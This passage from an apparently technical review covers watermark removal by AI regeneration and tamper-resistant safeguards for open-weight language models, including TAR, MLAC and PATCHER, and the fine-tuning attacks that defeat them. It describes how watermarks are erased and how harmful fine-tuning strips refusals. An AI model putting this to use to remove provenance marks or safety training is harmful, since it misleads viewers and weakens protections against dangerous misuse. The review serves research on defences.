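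StegaStamp was not trained against regeneration either, yet rotation hurt it far more than regeneration did. An and colleagues attribute its resistance to regeneration to its training on simulated printing and photography, though the strength of its watermark may also have helped.

The Tree-Ring result contradicts Zhao and colleagues, who still detected at least 99.8% of Tree-Ring marks after regeneration with a diffusion model. They reported results at one fairly low attack strength and allowed ten times as many false positives, which may explain much of the difference.

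StegaStamp did much worse against attacks designed for it. An and colleagues' benchmark led to "Erasing the Invisible", a public contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), the contest had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked images. Entrants in one track knew the watermarking method but not its secret parameters, and entrants in the other knew nothing about the method. The judges scored entries on image quality and on watermark detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

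The winning team fitted a redrawing network specifically to StegaStamp's marks. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), which describes the entry that came fifth out of 65, reports that overwriting the mark made it undetectable in all 150 test pictures. The quality loss was 0.130 on the contest's scale, where lower is better. StegaStamp's 94% in the earlier benchmark was against general-purpose regeneration, and it did not predict how well the mark would survive an attacker who had studied it.

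### Newer generators

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks. Regeneration did the most damage to watermarks added to finished images. After regeneration, decoders misread an average of 37% of bits on a collection of small images and 31% on a collection of large ones, where guessing would misread 50%.

Using larger images reduced errors after JPEG compression from 20% to 7%. Most decoders shrink a large image before reading the watermark, which averages out fine damage. This averaging doesn't help when a model has redrawn the content.

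Removing the watermark this way may not make the picture look worse either. Abud and colleagues found that pictures redrawn by a recent generator, FLUX, scored at or near the top on automatic measures of how good a picture looks by itself. The redrawn pictures did differ greatly from the originals on measures that compare the two, but someone who sees only the redrawn picture can't make that comparison.

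Detection also depends on which model regenerates the image. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) reports tests of a watermark for generators that compose an image piece by piece. The detector found every mark before the attacks, 76% after one ordinary regeneration (about 22 dB), and 14% after repeated regeneration (19 dB). When three other models redrew the images, it found 88%, 38% and 34%, although all three changed the pixels by about the same amount (roughly 20 dB). A designer who tested only the first of these three models would have greatly overestimated the watermark's robustness.

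*CLaW* (2026) also found that a watermark's survival can depend on the model that made the picture. Several of the watermarks tested survived regeneration well on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, but much less well on pictures from a version of FLUX.

### Adding regeneration to the training

As a remedy, An and colleagues suggest putting regeneration into the distortion layer. However, a diffusion model redraws a picture in many steps, and carrying the gradient back through all of them during training can take more memory than is available. The straight-through shortcut avoids this, but Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, found that training never succeeded when they used it from the start.

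Lu and colleagues looked for an edit that does similar damage to AI editing but takes less computation. They added coarse, medium and fine patterns to 1,000 pictures and had AI editing tools alter them. The tools mostly erased the medium and fine patterns and left the coarse ones. Several kinds of blur had the same effect, but JPEG compression did not. They therefore trained their watermark, VINE, on blurred pictures, which pushes the encoder to hide the message in coarse patterns. They then added a real AI editor, InstructPix2Pix, to the training, using the straight-through shortcut.

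The table gives detection rates at a 0.1% false positive rate for several versions. UltraEdit is an AI editor that was not used in training. A higher PSNR means a fainter mark.

| Encoder | Training | PSNR | Regeneration | InstructPix2Pix | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Common edits | 38.2 dB | 54.6% | 64.2% | 32.6% |
| Simple | Blur added | 35.9 dB | 86.9% | 81.0% | 62.1% |
| Simple | Blur, then InstructPix2Pix | 31.2 dB | 98.6% | 96.0% | 84.6% |
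| Large | Blur added | 40.5 dB | 91.0% | 96.3% | 80.9% |
| Large | Blur, then InstructPix2Pix | 37.3 dB | 99.7% | 97.5% | 86.9% |

Training on one editor helped against the other. With the simple encoder, detection after UltraEdit rose by 22 percentage points, but the mark also became about 70% stronger. The large encoder, which Lu and colleagues adapted from an image generator, gave a better result with a fainter mark, but it used more memory and marked images slightly more slowly.

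Some of the gain from training may come from stronger marks. The MBRS watermark was not trained on regeneration, but the detector still found 99.5% of its marks afterwards because they were very strong, at 27 dB. It found only 7.5% after UltraEdit, so strength alone doesn't explain VINE's results there. Even with the best version of VINE, the detector found the mark in only 36% of the frames tested when a model turned a marked picture into a short video. Lu and colleagues found that this process weakens coarse patterns as well as fine ones.

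Robust-Wide, another watermark trained on InstructPix2Pix, was the most consistent of the 26 added-on watermarks in Abud and colleagues' benchmark, which did not include VINE. It was nearly as robust as the best watermarks built into generators against most attacks, but not against regeneration. Training on one generative model seems to give useful protection against others, though still less than the best built-in watermarks provide.

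### Marks in the coarse structure or the starting noise

Both kinds of mark try to use features that a redrawn picture has to keep. VINE can add its coarse patterns to any picture, including a photograph. A mark in the starting noise influences the layout of the whole image, so it has to be added before the generator begins.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of an astronaut on a horse. An ordinary watermark leaves the picture looking almost the same, whereas Tree-Ring produces a visibly different picture of the same subject. For AI-made pictures this may matter little, since nobody was expecting the unmarked version. Abud and colleagues compared pictures from the same generators with and without built-in marks, and found quality differences of only a few percent, in both directions.

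In their tests, two starting-noise marks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, survived regeneration much better than added-on marks did. Tree-Ring's results in the earlier benchmark show that marking the starting noise has its own weaknesses. It survived compression and brightness changes but often failed after rotation or cropping. It also failed more than half the time after a faint adversarial change designed with the same encoder its detector uses. An and colleagues therefore warn companies against building watermarks on publicly available encoders.

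Attackers have also adapted to marks of this kind. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes CtrlRegen, a form of regeneration that redraws the picture from entirely fresh noise, so none of the marked noise carries over directly.

Coarse may not always be better. *BiSLW* (2026) describes a watermark trained on simulated regeneration and ordinary edits. The watermark is embedded in both the coarse and fine parts of a generator's internal description of the picture. Using the coarse part alone gave a fainter mark, but using the fine part alone gave one that held up better against combined attacks. This may differ from Lu and colleagues' finding because fine detail in that description is not the same as fine detail in the pixels.

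A starting-noise mark also doesn't work for a newspaper that wants to mark its photographs, or for a company that doesn't control the generator. Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID-Image to mark finished pictures so that it would work with any generator.

### What the law asks for

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act sets transparency duties that require companies to mark AI-made pictures, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final code on 10 June 2026 and gave 2 August 2026 as the date the duties take effect. The law firm PLMJ lists Article 50's four criteria for marking as effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. According to its summary of the code, the options for companies that sign it include digitally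 signed metadata and an invisible watermark that is difficult to remove.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* uses stronger wording, requiring large providers to offer users a visible label that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". According to a digest of the amending bill published by CalMatters, the same standard applies to the hidden mark that providers must include in AI-made images, video and audio. The first requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). From 1 January 2027, platforms that host generative AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that omit the required marks.

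Neither Article 50's four criteria nor California's standard names any transformation, so a company could show that its mark survives cropping and compression and call it robust. A regulator could answer that a mark isn't extraordinarily difficult to remove if a freely available image generator erases it in one pass. California's exception for what is technically feasible could support either view, though it gets harder to rely on as more marks survive regeneration.

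### Is ordinary handling enough?

Developers can reply that a watermark doesn't have to defeat a determined remover to be useful. Most people who share a picture only resize it, compress it or take a screenshot. These changes often strip out signed metadata, but a watermark can survive them and carry the same information. Gowal and colleagues argue that which threats matter depends on how a company deploys the watermark, and they treat it as one tool alongside metadata and reverse image search. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) takes the same approach to testing, measuring whether watermarks survive ordinary distribution rather than a motivated attacker.

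This is a good argument for labelling pictures that nobody is trying to disguise, but a much weaker one for catching fraud. Suppose people share 1,000 AI-made pictures, including ten from forgers who regenerated them first. If the mark survives ordinary handling 99% of the time and never survives regeneration, the detector finds about 980 of the 990 ordinary pictures and none of the ten forgeries. Anyone who takes a missing mark as a sign that a picture is real will accept all ten forgeries.

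Regeneration is also starting to become part of the ordinary handling of images. Someone who asks an AI editor to change a hat may find the background slightly changed too, because the tool redrew the whole image. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the detector for Adobe's TrustMark found 78% of watermarks after edits by InstructPix2Pix and 43% after edits by UltraEdit, although neither tool is designed to remove watermarks.

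## How are open-weight models trained to resist fine-tuning?

A safeguard in an open-weight model has to survive further training of the model.

A harmful fine-tuning run can be very short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to make a model give harmful answers. A separate filter on the model's output doesn't help, because whoever runs the model can delete the filter. The risk also grows as open-weight models improve, and according to *TamperBench* (2026) the best ones are only several months behind the best closed models.

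A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data from the start, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes. The other main approach is to simulate the attack by fine-tuning copies of the model as an attacker would, and adjusting the original until the fine-tuning stops working.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed this approach for language models in *Self-Destructing Models*. They aimed to make harmful fine-tuning so difficult that an attacker would do just as well starting from an untrained network, but they did not expect to make it impossible.

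Let *A*(*w*, *n*) be the best accuracy an attacker can reach on a harmful task by fine-tuning weights *w* on *n* examples, and let *r* be the random weights of an untrained network. The released model gives the attacker an advantage of

*A*(*w*, *n*) − *A*(*r*, *n*)

If an attacker with 50 examples can reach 85% with the released model and 60% with an untrained one, the released model gives the attacker an advantage of 25 percentage points. An ideal self-destructing model reduces this advantage to zero or less on harmful tasks and stays useful for everything else.

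Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for *K* steps, producing weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₖ at the last step. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights *w* to

minimise *ℓ*(desired task, *w*) − average of *ℓ*(harmful task, *w*ᵢ) over the *K* steps

The minus sign makes the program raise the attacker's error while lowering the error on the desired task. The program also tunes the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer so that the attacker performs as well as possible.

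Training a model to maximise an attacker's error can fail when a task has only two possible answers. A model that is always wrong has the highest possible error, but an attacker can make it always right by reversing its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker rescale or reverse the model's outputs before they measured the attacker's error.

"Self-Destructing Models" tested MLAC on a very small language model, using professional biographies. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify the person's gender. The researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The attacker could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings and keep the best.

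After MLAC, the attacker did about as well as with an untrained network, regardless of the number of examples. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning, had no apparent effect on the attacker's results. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning protected against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one small model and one simple task. The developer also has to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it, and collecting examples is riskier when the task involves weapons rather than biographies.

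### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues extended the idea to a much larger model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights, using a method they called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Their threat model gives the attacker full access to the weights and enough computing power for a training run of, say, 500 steps. It excludes attackers who can afford a significant fraction of the original training cost, since they could train their own model without safeguards.

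TAR mainly aimed to keep the model from regaining expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It begins with a safeguard that does not have to resist tampering. For each word or word fragment in a hazardous text, training pushes the model's internal activations towards a fixed random pattern, while a second term in the training objective preserves the model's performance on ordinary text.

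The program then repeats the following loop 750 times:

1. Draw simulated attacks at random from a chosen set. Each one fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps.
2. Measure a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked weights, using hazardous text that the attack did not train on.
3. Measure a retain loss on the weights before the attack, using ordinary text.
4. Adjust the original weights to lower both losses, and discard the attacked weights.

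The retain loss has two parts. One is the model's usual error in predicting the next word, and the other is how far its internal activations have moved from those of a saved reference copy. If *t* is a simulated attack and *t*(*w*) is the model after it, the whole objective is to

minimise *λ*₁ E[*L*(*t*(*w*))] + *λ*₂ *R*(*w*)

where *L* is the tamper-resistance loss, *R* is the retain loss, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much each one counts. The first term has the same form as EOT's average over *t*(*x*′), except that *t* now alters billions of weights instead of the pixels of a picture.

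A simulated attack also differs from a camera angle in that it adapts to the safeguard. A ten-degree rotation is the same whatever the turtle looks like, but a fine-tuning run follows the gradients of the model it starts from. TAR still averages over its sampled attacks, as EOT does over its transformations, rather than searching for the most damaging attack in the set.

### The gradient shortcut

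To adjust the original weights exactly, the program would have to calculate how a small change to them would affect the model after all 64 steps of the attack. This may not be feasible for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead writes the attacked model as

*t*(*w*) = *w* + *c*

and treats *c*, the total change made by the attack, as a constant. The program computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones. This is the straight-through shortcut that watermark designers use for JPEG compression.

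The shortcut gets less accurate as the attack gets longer. Suppose a model has one weight, and each step of an attack moves it 1% of the remaining distance to the attacker's preferred value. If the developer shifts the starting weight by 1, the weight after 64 steps shifts by 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53. The shortcut assumes a shift of 1, so it overestimates the effect by a factor of about two. After 500 steps, the true shift is less than 0.01. In a real model, changes to some weights fade faster than changes to others, so the shortcut can get the direction wrong as well as the size.

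The example also shows why long attacks are hard to resist. After 500 steps, the attacker's result hardly depends on where the developer set the weight. To resist for longer, the developer has to find starting weights from which ordinary fine-tuning gets stuck before it reaches the attacker's goal. Henderson and colleagues similarly envisioned a starting point that is close to a good solution for the desired task but poorly placed for learning the harmful one.

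### Error or entropy

TAR's results depended heavily on the choice of tamper-resistance loss. MLAC maximises the attacker's error, which for a language model is usually the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error very high in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the error then fell quickly and stayed low for the remaining steps.

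They had more success maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next words. Suppose there are only four possible words:

| Prediction after the attack | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each word | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 99.7% for one wrong word, 0.1% for each of the others | 6.91 | 0.02 |

Training that maximises error favours confidently wrong predictions, whereas maximising entropy favours predictions spread evenly across the options, which give no hint of the right answer. With the entropy loss, training eventually kept the model's predictions close to even throughout the 64-step attack.

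Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a huge error in a few steps can outweigh low error in all the others. This cannot be the full explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues capped the error in their comparison and the attacker still recovered. They say the goal is to keep the attacker's error high and flat, not only to raise its starting point.

Refusal training used a different loss, because a model that answers a harmful request with random words has not refused it. This loss compares a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request and rewards the model for still preferring the refusal after the attack.

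### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development. The questions don't ask for dangerous information directly. Random guessing scores about 25%, so a good safeguard should keep the model's score near that level. The researchers measured general knowledge with MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

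For biosecurity, they trained against six simulated attacks of 64 steps and tested against 26 attacks of 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 26 attacks in the last column. RMU and LLMU are earlier methods for removing knowledge from a model.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
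| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| TAR's initial safeguard alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR's loop alone | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Full TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

RMU and LLMU hid the knowledge well until someone fine-tuned the model, and then most of it came back, whereas TAR kept most of it from returning. TAR's resistance came almost entirely from the loop, since the score after an attack was about the same without the initial safeguard. The initial safeguard mainly lowered the score before an attack.

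TAR also resisted fine-tuning attacks on the other two subjects. After the attacks, the TAR model scored 27.1% on chemical security and 28.6% on cybersecurity, compared with 47.8% and 46.4% for undefended models.

Training the biosecurity safeguard lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 percentage points, and the average drop across the three subjects was 10.6 points. A developer can keep more general knowledge by accepting weaker tamper resistance. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave the tamper-resistance loss a quarter of its usual weight, general knowledge rose to 62.5%, but biosecurity accuracy after attack also rose, from 35.2% to 39.9%.

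Ordinary users could still fine-tune the model. Training it on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when an attempt to recover the hazardous knowledge failed, the model usually lost much of its general knowledge. A biologist whose data happened to include restricted material could therefore end up with a damaged model.

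The results for refusals were much weaker. After five kinds of attack, the TAR model still complied with 63.9% of test prompts designed to get past its refusals, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model complied with 31.4% of the prompts, more than the ordinary model's 14.7%. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Attacks unlike the training attacks

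All six simulated attacks adjusted every weight in the model. Many people instead use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. TAR's resistance was uneven against this method and against some learning rates not used in the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to the choice of simulated attacks.

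An average over 26 attacks can hide such gaps, which matter because an attacker would choose one of the more effective attacks. If 20 of the attacks left the model at 28%, for example, the other six would have to average about 59% to give the reported 35.2%.

A developer who finds a gap before release can add the attack to the training set. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that switched between ordinary and hazardous text, and biosecurity accuracy reached 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the training, accuracy after the 500-step versions fell to 29.7%. The change also helped against other attacks, lowering the average over all 26 from 44.9% to 35.2%. However, some of the test attacks had already guided the design, so the final score is a less independent check.

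Tamirisa and colleagues also had to correct their first results because a software bug had made the test attacks present data in orders the simulated attacks had already used. After they fixed it, resistance was still consistent for 500 steps, but between 500 and 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the data.

### How long should the simulated attack be?

TAR's resistance to fine-tuning lasted well beyond the 64 steps simulated in training. Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulated attacks, the longer the attacker's error stayed high.

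Longer simulations cost more, because the program runs a new attack every time it adjusts the model. TAR saves some work by measuring its loss at many points along each run, so that one 64-step attack also counts as several shorter ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* describes a cheaper method, PATCHER, which uses each attack many times. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change to the weights, *δ*. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps to

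minimise ½ *S*(*w* + *δ*) + ½ *S*(*w*)

where *S* is the model's error in giving safe answers. The model therefore learns to refuse both as it is and with the recorded attack added to its weights. The program repeats this 15 times, with a new attack each time. That takes 4,500 attack steps in total, whereas a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 training steps would take 4.5 million.

PATCHER's designers also derived a limit on how wrong the training gradient can be when the real attack is longer than the simulated one. For small steps, the error relative to the true gradient is at most about

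*η*(*aT* + *b*(*T* − *K*))

where *η* is the size of each step, *T* is the length of the real attack, *K* is the length of the simulated one, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data. The second part disappears when the two attacks are equally long. The first part comes from the gradient shortcut and grows with the length of the real attack, however long the simulation is. The derivation also assumes that the attacker uses the same data as the developer.

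In tests on a small model, simulations of up to 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps and then levelled off, possibly because longer simulations follow the developer's data further in a direction that an attacker with different data would not take. PATCHER did lose much of its benefit when the attacker's data changed. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered after fine-tuning.

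| Attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the simulated attacks | 56.0 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 |

TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in the first of these tests, at 91.2%. The test measured refusals, which had been TAR's weaker area from the start.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, October 2026) found an even sharper difference between short and long simulations in a study of image generators. Artists can add a faint pattern to their pictures before posting them, to stop AI tools from editing or imitating them. Kang, Park and Ahn trained an image generator to support this protection by turning any protected picture into a high-contrast pattern. The attacker fine-tunes the generator until it treats protected pictures normally again.

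They tried two kinds of simulated attack. The short one lasted three to five steps. For the long one, the program ran a full pass through the training images, recorded the change to the weights, and started the short attack from the changed weights. This is similar to PATCHER's reuse of *δ*.

The protection score in the table measures how different an edit of a protected picture looks from the same edit of the unprotected original. A generator with no special training scores 0.225, so a score at or below that means the protection is gone. Fidelity measures how accurately the generator reproduces unprotected pictures, compared with its original version.

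| Training | Protection at release | Protection after 20 passes of the attack | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

All three generators protected pictures about equally well at release. The first two lost their protection within one pass of the attack, so the short simulations had no measurable benefit. To find out why, Kang and colleagues compared the simulations with the real attack. The short simulation had trained the generator to withstand only the beginning of the attack. After ten passes, the real attack had moved the weights about 50 times as far as a three-step simulation did, but less than twice as far as the long simulation.

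The long simulation reduced fidelity by about 5 dB, which raised the typical error in an unprotected picture from about 3% of the brightness range to about 5%. This affects everyone who uses the generator, including people who never asked for protection. The benefit also varied between runs, as a second run of the same training kept a score of 0.495 instead of 0.622.

Kang and colleagues used one fixed attack and did not adapt it to the defence. They also assumed that the attacker could not get the generator's original, unprotected parts. An attacker who had those parts would not need to fine-tune. They describe the gain as a delay for someone with a single consumer graphics card, "not security".

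### Four kinds of defence

Simulating an attack is only one way to train a model to resist fine-tuning. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) compared the training losses of fifteen defences and found that they take four basic forms. All four forms include an ordinary alignment loss *L*(*w*), which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on everything else.

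| What the developer prepares for | What the training minimises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any small change to the model | max *L*(*w* + *δ*) over small *δ*, + *λC*(*w*) | Vaccine |
| An attempt to reuse harmful information | *L*(*w*) − *βH*(*w*) + *αP*(*w*) | RepNoise |
| A simulated attack that turns *w* into *w*′ | *L*(*w*) + *λQ*(*w*′) | TAR |
| Any training that reduces harmful error | *L*(*w*) + *J*(*w*) | SEAM |

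*C* is the model's error on ordinary tasks and *H* is its error in producing harmful answers. *P*, *Q* and *J* are penalties that differ between defences, and *α*, *β* and *λ* are weightings.

The first form applies the worst-case training used for image classifiers to the model's internal activations. Vaccine makes the most damaging change to those activations that it can find within a size limit, and trains the model to keep refusing despite it. The developer has to choose that limit, but an attacker who keeps fine-tuning can change the activations by more than that.

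RepNoise tries to remove the information that an attacker would build on. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), its training makes the model worse at predicting harmful text, preserves its performance on harmless tasks, and pushes its internal activations on harmful text towards random noise. The original paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), reports that the noise alone removed less of the harmful information than the full method did, and that repeating the defence training more times left the model easy to attack.

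Even complete removal would not guarantee slow relearning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by constructing a model that contains no information about the right answers but learns them in a single step. A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates part of the reason. Suppose its output is *a* × *b* × *x*, where *x* is the input and *b* starts at 0. The output is then always 0, so it gives no information. But if an attacker trains *b*, each step changes the output in proportion to *a*². The model therefore learns 100 times as fast with *a* = 10 as with *a* = 1, although the two versions behave identically at release.

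The third form covers MLAC, TAR and several defences with much shorter simulations. Booster, for example, simulates one training step on harmful data and penalises the model according to how much that step reduces its error on that data. CTRAP also simulates one step, but then trains the resulting model to repeat a fixed error message in reply to ordinary requests. If a real attack has the same effect, the attacker ends up with a useless model.

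Of the fifteen defences, only CTRAP and the two of the fourth form are mainly meant to ruin the model in this way. The other twelve are designed to keep it from learning harmful behaviour at all. Zloczower and colleagues put MLAC among the twelve, despite the name "self-destructing models", because its training keeps the attacker's error high and doesn't deliberately damage the model's other abilities.

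SEAM, an example of the fourth form, links harmful and ordinary learning without simulating an attack. Let *h* be the gradient of the model's harmful error and *g* the gradient of its error on ordinary tasks. A small fine-tuning step of size *η* that reduces the harmful error changes the ordinary error by about

−*η* (*g* · *h*)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients *g* and *h* point in opposite directions, which makes *g* · *h* negative. If *g* · *h* is −2 and *η* is 0.1, a fine-tuning step toward harmful behavior raises the ordinary error by 0.2. The attacker therefore can't make the model harmful without also making it less capable.

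This holds for an attacker who trains only on harmful examples, but one who also trains on ordinary tasks could try to repair the damage at the same time. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which introduced SEAM, tested several adaptive attacks but not those that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities, which it left for future work.

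## Do these safeguards last once the weights are released?

Most of these safeguards do not last long once people other than their designers attack them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the published attacks on RepNoise and TAR with small changes, and both defences often failed.

The original RepNoise tests presented the harmful examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three versions of the attack, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2 model.

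TAR's designers reported that two of their attacks failed completely and that a third brought the model's biosecurity score back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. Every attack raised the score above 60% at least once. Llama-3-8B scores about 70% without any safeguard.

The published results for both defences fell within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate as single measurements. But an attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

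Other small changes to the tests also made the safeguards look weaker. When Qi and colleagues replaced each team's training program with a widely used standard one, the attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise lost its advantage over the undefended model. A slightly different training schedule was enough to defeat TAR. Some of the original attacks had produced huge gradients in their first few steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these misdirected the weight updates and damaged the model. The new schedule mostly avoided this problem, and the attack succeeded consistently. TAR had apparently made the start of fine-tuning unstable without removing the knowledge.

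Even the format of the questions affected TAR's scores. The first released version scored about 25% on the standard biosecurity test, the same as guessing, but over 45% when the same questions were put in the model's usual chat format. Meanwhile, TAR's designers had found a fault in its training data and released a second version. This version no longer had the weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?".

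Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A similar claim for a model would specify which kinds of fine-tuning it can withstand and for how long. The RepNoise and TAR papers did state limits, and Qi and colleagues mostly stayed within them in their tests.

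### Weak attacks and strong attacks

On a much larger scale, *TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against nine kinds of attack. For each attack on each model, a program tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful. Harmfulness here is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests.

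An attack counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search sometimes produced models that complied with harmful requests but were of little use. One attack on Qwen3-8B, for example, cut the model's score from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, at least one attack on each model raised its harmfulness above 0.74. The researchers then built seven defences and applied each to three models. Four defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge, yet average harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70.

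Many of these defences were designed to stop weaker attackers, so the researchers also tuned the settings of two of them, Booster and a version of TAR, specifically against a milder attack. This attack used less training and only a small share of harmful data. They then ran both the mild attack and the full-strength one on the tuned models.

Tuning helped against the mild attack. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base Llama-3-8B model. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned defences also usually damaged general knowledge less than the same defences with their original settings. But the full-strength attack still raised harmfulness to at least 0.82 on every model, whether or not the defence was tuned.

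Booster's result on Qwen3-8B shows that preparing for an expected attack can work very well when the expectation is right. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could benefit from this because it can screen customers' data and limit how long they train. Someone who downloads the weights faces neither restriction and can choose the stronger attack.

### What TAR costs

TAR did a little better than the other defences in these tests. The worst attack scored 0.12 lower on harmfulness against the version its designers released than against the undefended model. When the *TamperBench* team trained TAR themselves, TAR lowered average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

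The released version also lost a great deal of ability. Before any attack, it scored about 18% on *TamperBench*'s general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Qi and colleagues measured an even larger drop on school-level mathematics problems, from 74% to 5%. TAR's designers reported a much smaller loss, but they used an easier test of general knowledge.

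A model damaged in this way can still score well on a test that measures only safety. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) therefore multiplies a safety score by a capability score at regular points during an attack and averages the results. The safety score is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong. TAR's safety score averaged about 92%, the kind of result its designers wanted, but its capability score averaged only 14%, and it came last of eleven models. Guessing would get about 75% of four-option questions wrong, so the TAR model was evidently failing to give usable answers.

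### Training for longer

An attacker doesn't need a clever method if continuing to train the model is enough to defeat its safeguards. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. Each of the 72 defended runs made three full passes through the same harmful examples, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way. They did not adapt the attack to any of the defences.

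In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale, and in most runs it rose during the first pass. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three passes. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

The count of 72 out of 72 makes the defences look more alike than they were, because it includes rises as small as 0.022. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. Capability is the share of correct answers on 600 general questions.

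| Defence and model | Harmfulness at end | Capability at release | Capability at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr | under 0.07 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

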